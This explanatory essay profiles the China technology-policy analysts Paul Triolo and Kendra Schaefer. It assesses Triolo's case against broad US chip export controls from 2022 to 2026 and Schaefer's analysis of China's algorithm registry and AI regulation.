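# Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer on Chinese technology policy

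## Who the two analysts are and how they work

Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer are analysts who explain Chinese technology policy to companies and investors. Triolo works at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy in Washington, and Schaefer works at Trivium China, a consultancy in Beijing. Both also publish much of their analysis openly.

Their subjects only partly overlap. Triolo writes mainly about semiconductors and US export controls, which ban or require licenses for the sale of certain goods, software and know-how abroad. Schaefer writes mainly about how the Chinese government regulates data, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). He argues at length about what Washington ought to do, while she mostly describes what Beijing is doing, so his views on US policy can be attributed to her only where the two have written together.

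### Paul Triolo

Triolo started as an engineer, with a degree in electrical engineering from Pennsylvania State University and a job at a semiconductor testing firm in Silicon Valley, according to *Paul Triolo*, the biography on the site of his employer, DGA Group. He turned his attention to China in 1987, when he read a newspaper story about the country's rise. He was then working in the chip industry, translating Russian and just starting to study international relations, according to Table.Media's *Paul Triolo* (2022).

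He then spent more than 25 years in the US government, mostly analysing China as a scientific, technological and cyber power. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, credits him as lead drafter of several "national estimates" (formal assessments for senior officials) on Chinese innovation, industrial policy and cyberspace. He also provided analysis for the president. He now differs from analysts who start from national security, but he has had to answer the same questions they do.

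He then joined Eurasia Group, a consultancy that assesses political risk for businesses, where he founded and ran the Geo-Technology practice. It advised clients on the risks that arise when politics, new technology, security threats and regulation interact. Its subjects included cybersecurity, internet governance, 5G networks, AI and financial technology, according to DigiChina's *Paul Triolo*. In 2018 he discussed "Made in China 2025", Beijing's plan to upgrade its industry, on a Carnegie China podcast, and he joined a ChinaFile debate on whether the United States should start a trade war over technology.

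The best public record of Triolo's thinking is four long articles on China's chip industry. *Paul Triolo*, his author page at the US policy journal American Affairs, lists them with summaries. The earliest reviews four years of tightening US rules under the first Trump administration, and the later ones follow the industry through each new round. All four examine how Chinese firms, ministries and city governments are reorganising themselves in response.

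Triolo is now a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge and its technology policy lead, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's 2026 speaker biography, *Paul Triolo*, confirms. He also holds an honorary senior fellowship at the Center for China Analysis, which is part of the Asia Society Policy Institute. He has taken part in "Track 2" dialogues (unofficial talks between experts) with China on semiconductors, export controls, AI and data, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Paul Triolo*.

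### Kendra Schaefer

Schaefer came to policy from design. She has been in China since 2002 and began as a "pixel-pusher" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Kendra Schaefer*), building interfaces for foreign firms entering the Chinese market. She then moved into consulting on how Chinese users behave and what they find usable, and has worked on more than 150 digital projects for small businesses and multinationals.

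By 2022 she was leading two projects at Trivium. One studied trends in user experience, which was close to her earlier work. The other, Social Credit Watch, tracked the development of China's social credit system, a loose collection of government records, blacklists and ratings meant to show whether companies and people obey the law and pay their debts. Many agencies are involved, and much of the work is finding out who collects which data, in what format, and who else can see it. Her experience building digital products for the Chinese market helped with this.

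Her work has since widened to technology policy in general. The Hinrich Foundation's profile *Kendra Schaefer*, from 2024 or earlier, describes her as a Trivium partner who leads the firm's technology policy research and edits Tech Blips, a daily brief for paying subscribers. Her exact title in late 2026 is less certain than Triolo's because only his biographies run to 2026.

Much of what Schaefer reads comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public-facing AI. The CAC writes rules for platforms and AI developers and requires companies to file certain algorithms and AI services with it. It publishes a record of those filings, the algorithm registry, which she has used to study the whole Chinese AI industry.

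### What an advisory firm sells

Trivium China publishes a free daily email on the main political and business news. Subscribers pay for daily analysis, longer reports and online events. Clients at a higher tier get regular reports on what the government is doing in their sector, and custom research on any topic they choose. The firm tells companies they can hire a team of China analysts for less than the cost of one full-time employee. Investors, companies and governments buy Schaefer's research.

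DGA-Albright Stonebridge works more closely with individual clients. Triolo helps AI and semiconductor companies track regulation around the world and organise to deal with regulators in the United States, the European Union and China, according to Open to Debate's *Paul Triolo*. He also helps them plan "thought leadership", meaning speaking and publishing to gain standing on an issue.

A typical consultancy product is a briefing on a new rule. On 2 December 2024 the US government tightened its chip controls, and the next day The Asia Group, another Washington consultancy, published a summary, *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). It begins by reporting that the new controls cover 24 types of manufacturing equipment, three software tools and 140 Chinese companies. Clients read such a briefing to find out whether their own products or customers are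 on the list.

Companies pay to learn what a rule requires, whether officials will enforce it, what is likely to come next and what they can still sell, but seldom to learn whether the rule makes the United States safer. Analysts in this business are therefore likely to be strong on how rules work in practice and what they cost, and to have less to offer on the military value of a given chip.

Triolo also has a clear financial interest. His firm advises semiconductor companies, consumer electronics makers, social media companies and others in the AI supply chain, as The Wire China's *Paul Triolo* discloses beneath his articles there. He has personally been the lead adviser for several AI companies. Chip companies lose sales when Washington tightens export controls, so when Triolo argues for narrower controls, he is arguing for what many of his firm's likely clients want. The disclosure lists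 sectors but not companies, so readers cannot match a particular article to a particular client.

This interest does not settle whether he is right. If he writes that a Chinese factory can make a certain chip, that is true or false regardless of who pays him. The interest is more likely to affect which questions he takes up and whose account of events he hears first. He also has a reason to forecast accurately, since clients who lose money on a bad forecast will look for another forecaster. That pressure does much less to discipline his recommendations, because no client loses money when a policy that suits it turns out badly for national security.

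Schaefer's position is different, though not free of interests. A firm that sells readings of Chinese government documents does better if clients believe the documents repay reading, and a firm in Beijing has reason to stay on tolerable terms with the authorities there. Neither interest points to a particular view of US export controls. (The think tanks on the other side of that argument have funders of their own.)

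### Industry talk and official texts

The two also differ in what they count as evidence. Triolo works from supply chains and conversations with people in the industry. *Paul Triolo*, an interview for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank where he was then a non-resident associate, is a fair example of this approach. Asked broad questions about the pandemic and about which technologies US policymakers should watch in 2022, he quickly turned to components: car parts made around Shanghai, chip supplies hit by freezing weather in Texas, the dozens of magnets in a Tesla, and rare earth motors that could reduce the power used by ordinary pumps, which he estimated at about 10% of the world's electricity.

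This method can pick up things that no official document contains. Triolo's American Affairs article on the events of 2024, for instance, reports that Chinese chip firms had become far more involved than before in the state's long-term industrial planning, and that firms across several supply chains were cooperating closely. Such claims are hard for a reader to check, because the people who know are executives and engineers who talk in private and have their own reasons for sounding confident or desperate. The fairest test is usually what the factories later produce.

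Schaefer works from regulatory texts and company filings. Trivium says its teams parse hundreds of Chinese government documents a day. These sources are public, so another analyst who reads Chinese can check her reading against them and dispute it. But a regulation is good evidence of what an agency wants on paper and weaker evidence of what its officials will enforce, and a filing shows that a company has registered a product but not that anyone uses it.

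### US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

Triolo's arguments about US policy concern a series of rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The first Trump administration mostly targeted individual companies, putting firms such as Huawei on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy US-controlled goods. The Biden administration added controls on whole classes of technology for all of China. It called its principle "small yard, high fence", meaning strict control of a few critical technologies and open trade in the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that one concern behind the controls was military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian and defence sectors.

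The first big rule came on 7 October 2022. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, it aimed to cut China off from high-end chips, the know-how behind them and chipmaking tools. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with versions for China that fell just under the limits, mainly because it slowed the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.

BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023. It began to assess a chip's total processing performance, which combines its speed with the size of the numbers it handles, and that performance per unit of chip area. BIS (2023) said the purpose was to restrict China's access to technologies that could "modernize its military capabilities". Nvidia adapted again with a new chip for China, the H20, a version of its H100 with less computing power but fast memory.

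According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, neither earlier rule had restricted AI memory chips for China as a whole, and Chinese firms had bought them in huge volumes. The December 2024 rule restricted them, along with the tools and the 140 companies in The Asia Group's count.

The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened export controls on chips. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that on 9 April 2025 the administration told it the H20 now needed a licence, because of the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The decision led to a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments in the results NVIDIA (2025) published the next month. In August BIS approved H20 sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

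On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further, saying he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, Fortune (2025) reported. The H200 belongs to the same older Hopper generation as the H20, but Nvidia had not weakened it for export. This time the sales would carry a 25% surcharge, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025).

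The conditions followed in January 2026, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had until then presumed that it would refuse licences for chips of this class. It would now judge applications for the H200 and its equivalents case by case, provided that:

- the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second;
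- shipments of the product to China and Macau stay within 50% of the volume shipped to US customers;
- exports do not delay any US order;
- an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips in each shipment, by sample if it chooses;
- the buyer screens its own customers, so that barred users cannot reach the chips remotely.

The testing condition means that chips made abroad must pass through the United States, where they face a new 25% tariff. Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration’s New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026) notes that exporters generally cannot reclaim the tariff when the chips leave again. The law firm also notes that the softer policy covered customers inside China but not Chinese companies' operations elsewhere, so a company could hope to get H200s in Shanghai while its subsidiary in Singapore would almost certainly be refused.

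Overseas operations became the focus for the rest of the year. On 31 May BIS issued guidance that exporters need a licence to send advanced computing products to any firm with a Chinese parent, wherever the firm is (summarised in Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). A Chinese company could still rent access to Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre that somebody else owned.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers this case. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and credited the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold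 as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 570 chips at January's ceiling of 21,000 units each. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered customers. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

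## The case against broad export controls

Triolo believes that the export controls imposed since 2022 have harmed the United States more than they have helped it. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay he wrote for the Asia Society in early 2026, he argues that Washington promised to guard a few critical technologies but ended up restricting whole supply chains. He wants to keep export controls, but have them cover much less and change as the technology does.

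### A bigger yard and older limits

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the "small yard, high fence" principle in autumn 2022. He also said the United States had to keep as large a lead over China as possible, and called computing, biotechnology and green technology national security imperatives. Triolo finds these statements hard to reconcile, because those fields include the supply chains for chips, medicines, wind turbines, electric cars and batteries. His complaint fits semiconductors best, since nearly all the controls he criticises concern chips and chipmaking tools, and he gives no example of a comparable rule for wind turbines or medicines.

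His next objection is that fixed limits age quickly. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process. The October 2022 rule restricted tools for Chinese factories making any of three products, as Triolo set out in American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*, his Spring 2024 article:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, at 16/14 nm or below;
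- NAND memory, which stores data in phones and data centres, with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the circuits fit together) of 18 nm or less.

The leading manufacturers were already producing logic chips at 7 and 5 nm, so, according to Triolo, nobody in the industry considered 16/14 nm advanced. The limits on AI chips became outdated even faster. Nvidia's H20 met the 2023 limits but was well suited to inference (running finished models), just as inference was becoming a larger part of AI work. US officials then changed the limits again.

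This objection assumes that "advanced" should mean close to the best in the world. US officials seem to have based the limit on China's own capabilities. One of their aims, Triolo wrote in the Spring 2024 American Affairs article, was to keep Chinese firms from moving to FinFET, a three-dimensional transistor. The Defense Department had also grown concerned that summer about reports that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make some layers of a chip at 7 nm. Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of the tools, wanted the line at 10 nm or below. A limit of 16/14 nm makes more sense as an attempt to push SMIC back than as a description of the frontier. That attempt has not worked well, since Triolo says Chinese chipmakers were all operating beyond the 2022 limits by early 2026.

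### Lost sales and lost sight

Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so a company that loses a large market has less to spend on its next product. CSIS analysts have warned that US firms could lose their competitiveness this way. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) applied the argument to Nvidia's H20 chip, saying the US market alone is too small to support globally competitive technology firms. It cited Nvidia's early estimate that the April 2025 restriction would cost $5.5 billion, about a billion more than the company eventually booked.

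Triolo worries most about the US toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. He cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that the controls imposed significant costs on the US firms whose technologies they were meant to protect. He goes further and predicts that the controls will cripple US toolmakers. When supporters of the controls point to these companies' healthy share prices, he answers that share prices are a poor guide to a firm's ability to fund research over five or ten years. That is a fair reply, but he offers no figures showing that research budgets have shrunk.

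The controls also leave Washington with less information about China's chip industry. The 2022 rule restricted US citizens and residents as well as machines, so American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from Chinese factories, where they had seen firsthand what those factories could do. Chinese firms became more guarded too. In his November 2024 American Affairs article, *The Evolution of China’s Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, Triolo reports that the industry's association warned members that May against disclosing technical information to the media and outside consultants. He compares this with supercomputing, where China largely stopped announcing new machines after the United States imposed controls in 2015. His own research has suffered as well. In CSIS's *China’s Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls*, he wrote that the subject had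 become much more sensitive since 2021.

### How memory controls trained Chinese toolmakers

Triolo's most detailed example is memory chips. Before October 2022, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main NAND producer, could make US and Japanese equipment suppliers compete for its business, and a Chinese toolmaker had little chance of selling to it. Chipmaking tools improve mainly through use, as engineers run silicon wafers through them, find out what goes wrong and adjust the machine. A factory with good foreign tools has no reason to give up output to help another company improve its tools.

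The 2022 rule took away YMTC's choice. It was especially hard on memory makers because memory is a commodity with no market for old generations, whereas a logic chipmaker can keep selling 28 nm chips for years. YMTC laid off thousands of employees in January 2023. It turned to two Chinese toolmakers, Naura and AMEC, at first partly for replacement parts and increasingly for the machines themselves. CXMT, the leading Chinese DRAM maker, lost access to US tools in January 2025, which gave Chinese toolmakers a second place to improve their machines.

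Memory was also easier to learn on, because it does not need the most advanced lithography (printing circuit patterns with light), which is China's weakest point. It depends heavily on etching, which cuts patterns into the wafer, and deposition, which lays down thin films. According to Triolo's latest American Affairs article, *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), AMEC had installed more than 5,000 etching chambers by the end of 2024, and Naura has reported 3,000. YMTC now has an all-Chinese production line for advanced NAND.

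Toolmakers can then apply these skills to logic chips. SMIC cannot buy the best lithography machines, so it makes 7 nm chips by multipatterning, which means printing and etching the same layer several times to get finer lines than the machine can print in one pass. Every extra pass requires precise etching and deposition, and Naura's tools are already central to this work. One industry insider told Triolo that the switch from foreign to domestic tools was the "largest unforced technology transfer in history".

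The construction of AI data centres pushed demand for memory to record levels. The controls were holding back YMTC and CXMT and also made it harder for Samsung and SK Hynix, the big South Korean producers, to expand their plants in China. This reduced the world's supply of memory during a boom that Triolo expects to last for years.

Most of this is persuasive, but the controls did not start the shift to Chinese suppliers. Naura was already taking business from Western firms before October 2022, as Triolo reported in 2024. It then grew quickly, forecasting a 42–57% rise in revenue for 2023, and replaced US suppliers at the plants the rule covered. The move from memory to logic is less certain. Triolo mostly describes it as still to come, and AMEC's claim that its tools work at "5 nm and beyond" comes from the company's public material.

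The controls hurt Chinese memory makers immediately but strengthened their suppliers over several years. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI will matter most could therefore accept the whole account and still support the controls.

### Huawei, SMIC and Triolo's growing confidence

Triolo has become surer of his conclusion over time. In 2021, in American Affairs' *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry*, he described how hawks in the first Trump administration came to see US dominance in design software and other tools as leverage over Chinese companies. By spring 2024 he could show that this leverage was limited, because Huawei had released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made using well-known techniques and lithography machines it already owned. Triolo concluded that chipmaking is applied science, in which many difficult paths lead to similar performance,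 so a country that loses one will look for another. In a 2026 interview with the newsletter aiproem, he argued that the controls had pushed China to improve whole systems, including packaging, memory, software and cloud services, and that whether it can catch up with Nvidia is too narrow a question.

Triolo's November 2024 American Affairs article was more cautious. China's main planning agency had chosen Huawei to lead the industry and, in one observer's words, had given it "a blank check". But most industry observers thought SMIC could get no further than 5 nm with its existing machines, and Triolo wrote that China seemed unlikely to "catch up" with the rest of the world.

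Fifteen months later he declared that the US strategy of cutting off China's access to key technologies had failed. By then the evidence on toolmakers had become stronger, but the evidence on finished AI chips had improved much less. In 2024 he estimated that about 40% of the Ascend 910B AI chips SMIC made for Huawei worked. In the 2026 American Affairs article he reports that a wafer that fits roughly 60 Ascend chips yields fewer than ten good ones, or 15% at most. The two figures may refer to different models, and bigger chips are harder to make. The same article gives three million AI chips a year as an upper bound for Chinese production, assuming 100,000 wafers with 30 good chips on each. With nine good chips per wafer, the total would be 900,000.

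Triolo acknowledges much of this. He notes that nobody had yet taken apart a Chinese product and clearly found a 5 nm chip that SMIC was making at commercial scale, and he did not expect Chinese AI firms to move away from Nvidia in 2026. He also rejects rumours that would help his case, such as a report that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, would order 40 billion yuan of Ascend chips.

Still, many of Triolo's claims depend on unnamed people in the industry. He says that five experienced insiders reviewed the 2026 article and that his contributors have no clear policy agenda. Yet he refuses to use data from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, because he believes it has a stake in showing that the controls work. By that standard, he should also be wary of toolmakers who tell him the controls are ruining them.

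Triolo sees almost no benefit from the controls. He says that officials did no cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 rule and that Chinese labs keep releasing better models. He also wrote that there was no evidence that any military had gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. Requiring a decisive capability is a demanding test, and China's progress under the controls does not show how fast it would have moved without them. Triolo's own reports of low yields and scarce memory suggest that the controls slowed at least some of its work.

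### Rare earths

On 4 April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth elements and related magnets. These magnets go into many industrial products and, Triolo says, into every US missile guidance system. On 9 October Beijing announced wider controls, which it suspended as part of a trade truce, but the April licensing requirement stayed in force. Triolo expects China's control of these materials to constrain US policy for at least a decade, and doubts that Beijing will ever license them for American military use. A senior Chinese trade official explained in late October that "we cannot have rare earths coming back to us in missile guidance systems".

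Triolo presents the rare earth licensing as Beijing's answer to US chip controls, but this is only a partial explanation. The more immediate provocation was President Trump's sweeping tariffs, which he imposed two days before China announced the licensing. Triolo's explanation fits China's earlier restrictions better. China put gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, under licence in 2023, and by late 2024 it had also tightened exports of graphite and antimony, while Washington was tightening its chip rules. Schaefer's colleagues at Trivium China pointed out in 2026 that Beijing can use rare earths to apply pressure at unusually little economic cost, and that the licences also let it see who uses its materials. Given these advantages, Beijing might well have found another occasion to restrict them.

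### What Triolo would change

Triolo compares three policies: banning all exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, keeping the existing limits, or adopting a sliding scale. On a sliding scale the limit rises as the best technology improves, so older products become exportable. He favours this option and makes several specific proposals:

- "Advanced" AI chips would begin with Nvidia's Rubin generation, due later in 2026 when he wrote, or with Feynman, due in 2028.
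- "Advanced" manufacturing would begin at 3 or 2 nm instead of 16/14 nm, and the controls on tools would move accordingly.
- The United States would lift all controls on memory and on the tools for making it, and take memory companies such as YMTC off the Entity List.
- A standing panel of industry experts would advise the government on the effects of rule changes, and officials would regularly review the limits and their economic cost.
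- Enforcement would concentrate on the newest hardware and stop chasing smugglers of older chips such as Nvidia's A100.

Triolo would also like Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to agree on common limits, but he thinks they will do so only if the list of controls is short. He notes that South Korea and Japan never accepted the controls on memory.

This plan would still withhold the best US technology from China, but it would loosen controls much more than the decision to sell the H200 did. Nvidia's most advanced generation on the market at the time was Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200. Controls that started at Rubin would have let China buy Blackwell chips while US companies were still installing them, and controls that started at Feynman would have restricted no chip then on sale.

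Triolo argues that the controls on chipmaking tools are inconsistent with those on chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 with a 5 nm process, so Washington is willing to sell China 5 nm chips while refusing it the tools to make 14 nm ones. He discussed this contradiction on the Sinica Podcast in December 2025. But a government could reasonably sell the chips and withhold the machines, because a chip does a limited amount of work while a machine can make chips for years. Triolo also leaves open whether his 3 nm line would allow sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind, which TSMC uses at 5 nm and China cannot buy.

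The memory proposal is the hardest to reconcile with Triolo's own research. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips. In the 2026 American Affairs article, Triolo calls HBM "one of the principal gating factors" in Huawei's plans and names CXMT as the only mainland firm with a well-evidenced path to making it in meaningful quantities. Selling American tools to CXMT would therefore help Huawei where it is weakest. Triolo's claim that the memory controls serve no national security purpose is plausible for phone storage but hard to defend for HBM.

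It is also unclear whether Chinese buyers would come back. Triolo argues that relaxing the tool controls is the only way for Washington to hold back China's toolmakers. But he reports that Chinese officials now informally expect new factories to buy at least half their tools at home and usually reject plans that fall short, though they allow more leeway for advanced production. Beijing probably also told companies not to buy the H20 AI chip after Trump had approved it. In *Back to the Future*, Rhodium Group accepts much of Triolo's diagnosis, saying that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. But it doubts that relaxing them would work, because Beijing no longer wants to depend on American technology even when Washington is willing to sell it.

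### Schaefer on export controls

Schaefer has said much less about US controls, and has mostly explained them. Her most detailed comments came in late May 2025, after news broke that BIS had told suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design chips, to stop selling to China. In *Weaponizing supply chains*, an episode of Trivium China's podcast, she explained why this was a choke point. China had been trying to make its own EDA software for 10 to 15 years without much success. Three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, held roughly 85–90% of the Chinese market, and customers rarely switch because they build their whole design process around one set of tools. She agreed that Chinese suppliers would gain if the three left. How quickly they would gain depended on whether customers ran the software on their own computers or through the cloud, where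 a supplier could cut them off at once. She said she did not know which they did.

Schaefer was more critical of how Washington was using its controls. BIS had sent letters to companies without publishing a rule, and a few weeks earlier it had issued guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world. She could not tell whether these were bargaining moves or a preview of lasting policy. If they were bargaining moves, she said, Beijing would recognise the tactic because it uses it all the time. It would probably "double down on critical minerals", and the two sides would tussle over "silly export restrictions" until somebody started behaving like an adult. The EDA restriction turned out to be temporary.

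Schaefer was more concerned that the Trump administration seemed undecided about whether export controls were a non-negotiable matter of national security, as they had been under Biden, or something to trade away. She and Triolo both expect controls to provoke retaliation over minerals, but in those remarks she did not endorse a sliding scale or an end to memory controls.

Schaefer's later podcasts also focus on what governments are likely to do. Trivium China's *Dueling AI Development Strategies* (2025) covers Washington's conflicting signals on chip sales and how Beijing saw them. In July 2026 she discussed controls that China itself might impose. The Ministry of Commerce had reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer Zhipu about export controls that could affect how they release model weights, the learned numbers that make an AI model work. According to Trivium China,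 Beijing was trying to keep Chinese models competitive while limiting security risks and keeping the technology under control.

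## How they read Beijing's regulatory aims

Triolo and Schaefer both think Chinese regulators want to control what the AI industry shows the public and also want Chinese companies to succeed. Officials never give up either aim, but their priorities shift, and the two analysts try to work out from rules, drafts and plans which one officials currently favor.

### Several crackdowns at once

In 2020 and 2021 Chinese regulators stopped the financial firm Ant Group from listing its shares, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. From abroad this looked like one campaign. Dreyer, in *Crackdown or Reform?*, interviewed Schaefer in 2021 for the magazine of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, and she said that different regulators were running four separate ones:

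- The central bank was going after reckless lending by financial technology firms.
- The market regulator was pursuing monopolies, illegal mergers and misuse of algorithms.
- The securities regulator was looking at the offshore structures that companies use to list abroad.
- The CAC and the industry ministry were enforcing laws on data and network security.

Public complaints also contributed, including parents' anger at the cost of private tutoring. Schaefer said that almost all of these efforts had been building for five to fifteen years, but that leaders had only recently agreed on what a modern socialist technology sector should look like.

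She read the Didi case the same way. She estimated that only about 60% of its rides complied with local rules, yet the company had sought foreign capital. She thought Beijing wanted companies to obey the law at home first, not to force them to list there. On tutoring, she thought officials cared more about the birth rate than about foreign influence in classrooms, but she doubted that banning tutoring firms would lead to more births. It has not so far, as fertility was down to 1.0 children per woman in 2024.

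Schaefer had practice at this kind of reading from her work on social credit, where many agencies are also involved.

Singer and Sheehan, in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), describe regulation in the same period as more unified than Schaefer does. They argue that the Communist Party reasserted control because the economy and China's AI companies looked strong enough to withstand it. Schaefer better explains what each agency wanted, while Singer and Sheehan better explain why so many agencies could act at once. A company that followed only its own regulator in 2020 would have known what complaints to expect, but not how much political backing that regulator was about to get.

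### What the algorithm registry shows

The algorithm registry came out of Beijing's wish for control. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Matt Sheehan (2023) traces each term in Chinese rules to its origin. He follows "algorithmic recommendation" back to 2017, when the Party attacked ByteDance's news apps because their algorithms determined what people read. That concern led to a 2021 regulation that created the registry. Companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people must tell the CAC how they trained the algorithms and on what data, and must assess the algorithms' security. The public sees only part of each filing. The CAC later extended the requirement to "deep synthesis" (a term Tencent promoted to replace "deepfakes") and to generative AI.

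Schaefer realised that these filings were also a census of the industry. For Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, she combined all the deep synthesis and generative AI records up to April 2025. She called each entry a generative algorithmic tool (GAT), a term that covers both leading language models and programs that make product photos for online shops.

| Tools in the registry, April 2025 | Number | Share |
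|---|---|---|
| All tools | 3,739 | 100% |
| Deep synthesis filings | 3,234 | 86% |
| Generative AI filings | 505 | 14% |
| Business tools with programming access | 1,104 | 30% |
| Tools from owners with state ties | about 834 | 22% |
| Tools from foreign multinationals | 19 | 0.5% |

The records contain 2,353 company names, which Schaefer rounded down to about 2,000 companies because many are subsidiaries. To find the serious developers, she used the CAC records' distinction between tools that other developers can use through a programming interface and consumer products that may run on somebody else's model. She reasoned that a company doing advanced work would probably offer a tool with an interface, so she counted only those, leaving 1,104 tools from about 650 companies.

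More than half of the tools were for general purposes or for making images, sound and video. Education had 222 and health 203, but agriculture had only 11. The education entries included maths and language tools from TAL and Gaotu, two companies from the tutoring sector that Beijing had shut down in 2021. Schaefer said at the time that tutoring firms were scrambling to rebrand.

Schaefer concluded that Chinese AI was in a "chaotic, all-out scramble", with companies building their own core technology to avoid depending on a rival's. With so many competitors, she thought, one was bound to produce something like DeepSeek. State-owned companies mostly supplied money and places to test AI. PetroChina, for example, needed help from Huawei, iFlytek and China Mobile to build its oil and gas model. The exceptions were China Mobile and the state research institutes, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences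 with at least 30 tools.

The picture of competition among mainly private companies is convincing for consumer and business software, but the registration figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Alibaba had 66 registrations and DeepSeek three, so the number of tools is a poor measure of who is ahead. Schaefer also suspected that most of the 971 tools with "large model" in their names were lightly modified copies of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. If so, far fewer companies were competing to invent AI than to sell it.

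The categories are also rough. Schaefer had DeepSeek assign each tool to one sector and checked a sample of 500. Her definition of state ties includes companies in which a state fund holds a small minority stake, yet she counted Huawei and ByteDance as private. She gives the three state telecoms companies a total of 75 tools, but her figures for each (41, 38 and 6) add up to 85. The registry covers only tools offered to the public, so it leaves out internal systems, unreleased research and anything secret. She admits most of these weaknesses, and she published the whole spreadsheet so that others could correct it.

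Schaefer expected the weaker developers to drop out, which has happened, and competition to move to applications. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) wrote that the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July had far fewer models on show than the hundred-plus of a year before. They also reported that DeepSeek was now partly state-owned and that central and local governments were seeking stakes in other start-ups. Under Schaefer's definition, DeepSeek's tools would now be classed as state tools, even if the same engineers were doing the same work.

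Singer and Sheehan used the filings to study the regulator instead. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Singer and Sheehan took the faster approvals as a sign that officials had become confident they could control what the models say. That is plausible, though companies also had many more products to file.

### The 2024 joint paper

The CAC's first draft of its generative AI rules, in April 2023, would have required training data and answers to be true and accurate, which no chatbot developer could guarantee. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version that July was much milder. In their 2024 paper for the National Bureau of Asian Research, *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*, Triolo and Schaefer looked at what regulators did next.

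Their best inference concerns TC260, the standards committee that turns the CAC's rules into technical requirements. In March 2024 TC260 indicated that developers should build only on models registered in China. Strict enforcement would have barred Chinese companies from using Llama and other Western open models, which were not registered and probably never would be. In late May TC260 issued a new draft without this requirement. Triolo and Schaefer took this to mean that regulators were, for the moment, more worried about hurting innovation than about the security of foreign models, though they did not expect the leeway to last.

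This is a good inference, because anyone who reads Chinese can compare the two texts and the change would have mattered a great deal to developers. But even with the ban left out of the draft, the CAC could still reject individual products. The same paper reports that Apple gave up trying to get a non-Chinese model approved for its phones in China. The leniency applied to Chinese companies that built on foreign models, not to foreign companies that wanted to sell theirs. This is more consistent with regulators wanting domestic firms to succeed than with a general relaxation of the rules.

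The paper's main forecast was wrong. Triolo and Schaefer thought Chinese developers had too few advanced chips to match American companies, and could probably stay competitive only by using open-source tools. They wrote that the critical question was whether Meta, Google and France's Mistral would keep releasing better models. DeepSeek released R1 about seven months later. By 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were Chinese. They included Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Americans were debating how far to rely on Chinese models.

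Some of the evidence was already in the paper. Triolo and Schaefer reported Alibaba's claim that its open model Qwen2 had beaten Llama-3 in maths and coding, and they calculated that stockpiled chips would be enough to train most models for another 12 to 18 months. They seem to have assumed that companies with less hardware would remain followers, but they also said that a shortage of Western models might push Chinese firms to build smaller, more efficient ones. Chinese firms did roughly that, although Western models were still available.

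Triolo and Schaefer did better with other forecasts. They expected price wars to drive out weaker developers, and suggested that ByteDance, Tencent and Kuaishou might benefit from their huge stores of video. Two years later, Graylin and colleagues found that video generation was the only AI service that brought in significant revenue within China. It is still unclear whether Huawei is the long-term answer to the shortage of training chips, as Triolo and Schaefer believed. Zhipu has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips, but leading Chinese developers still do most of their training on Nvidia-class hardware abroad.

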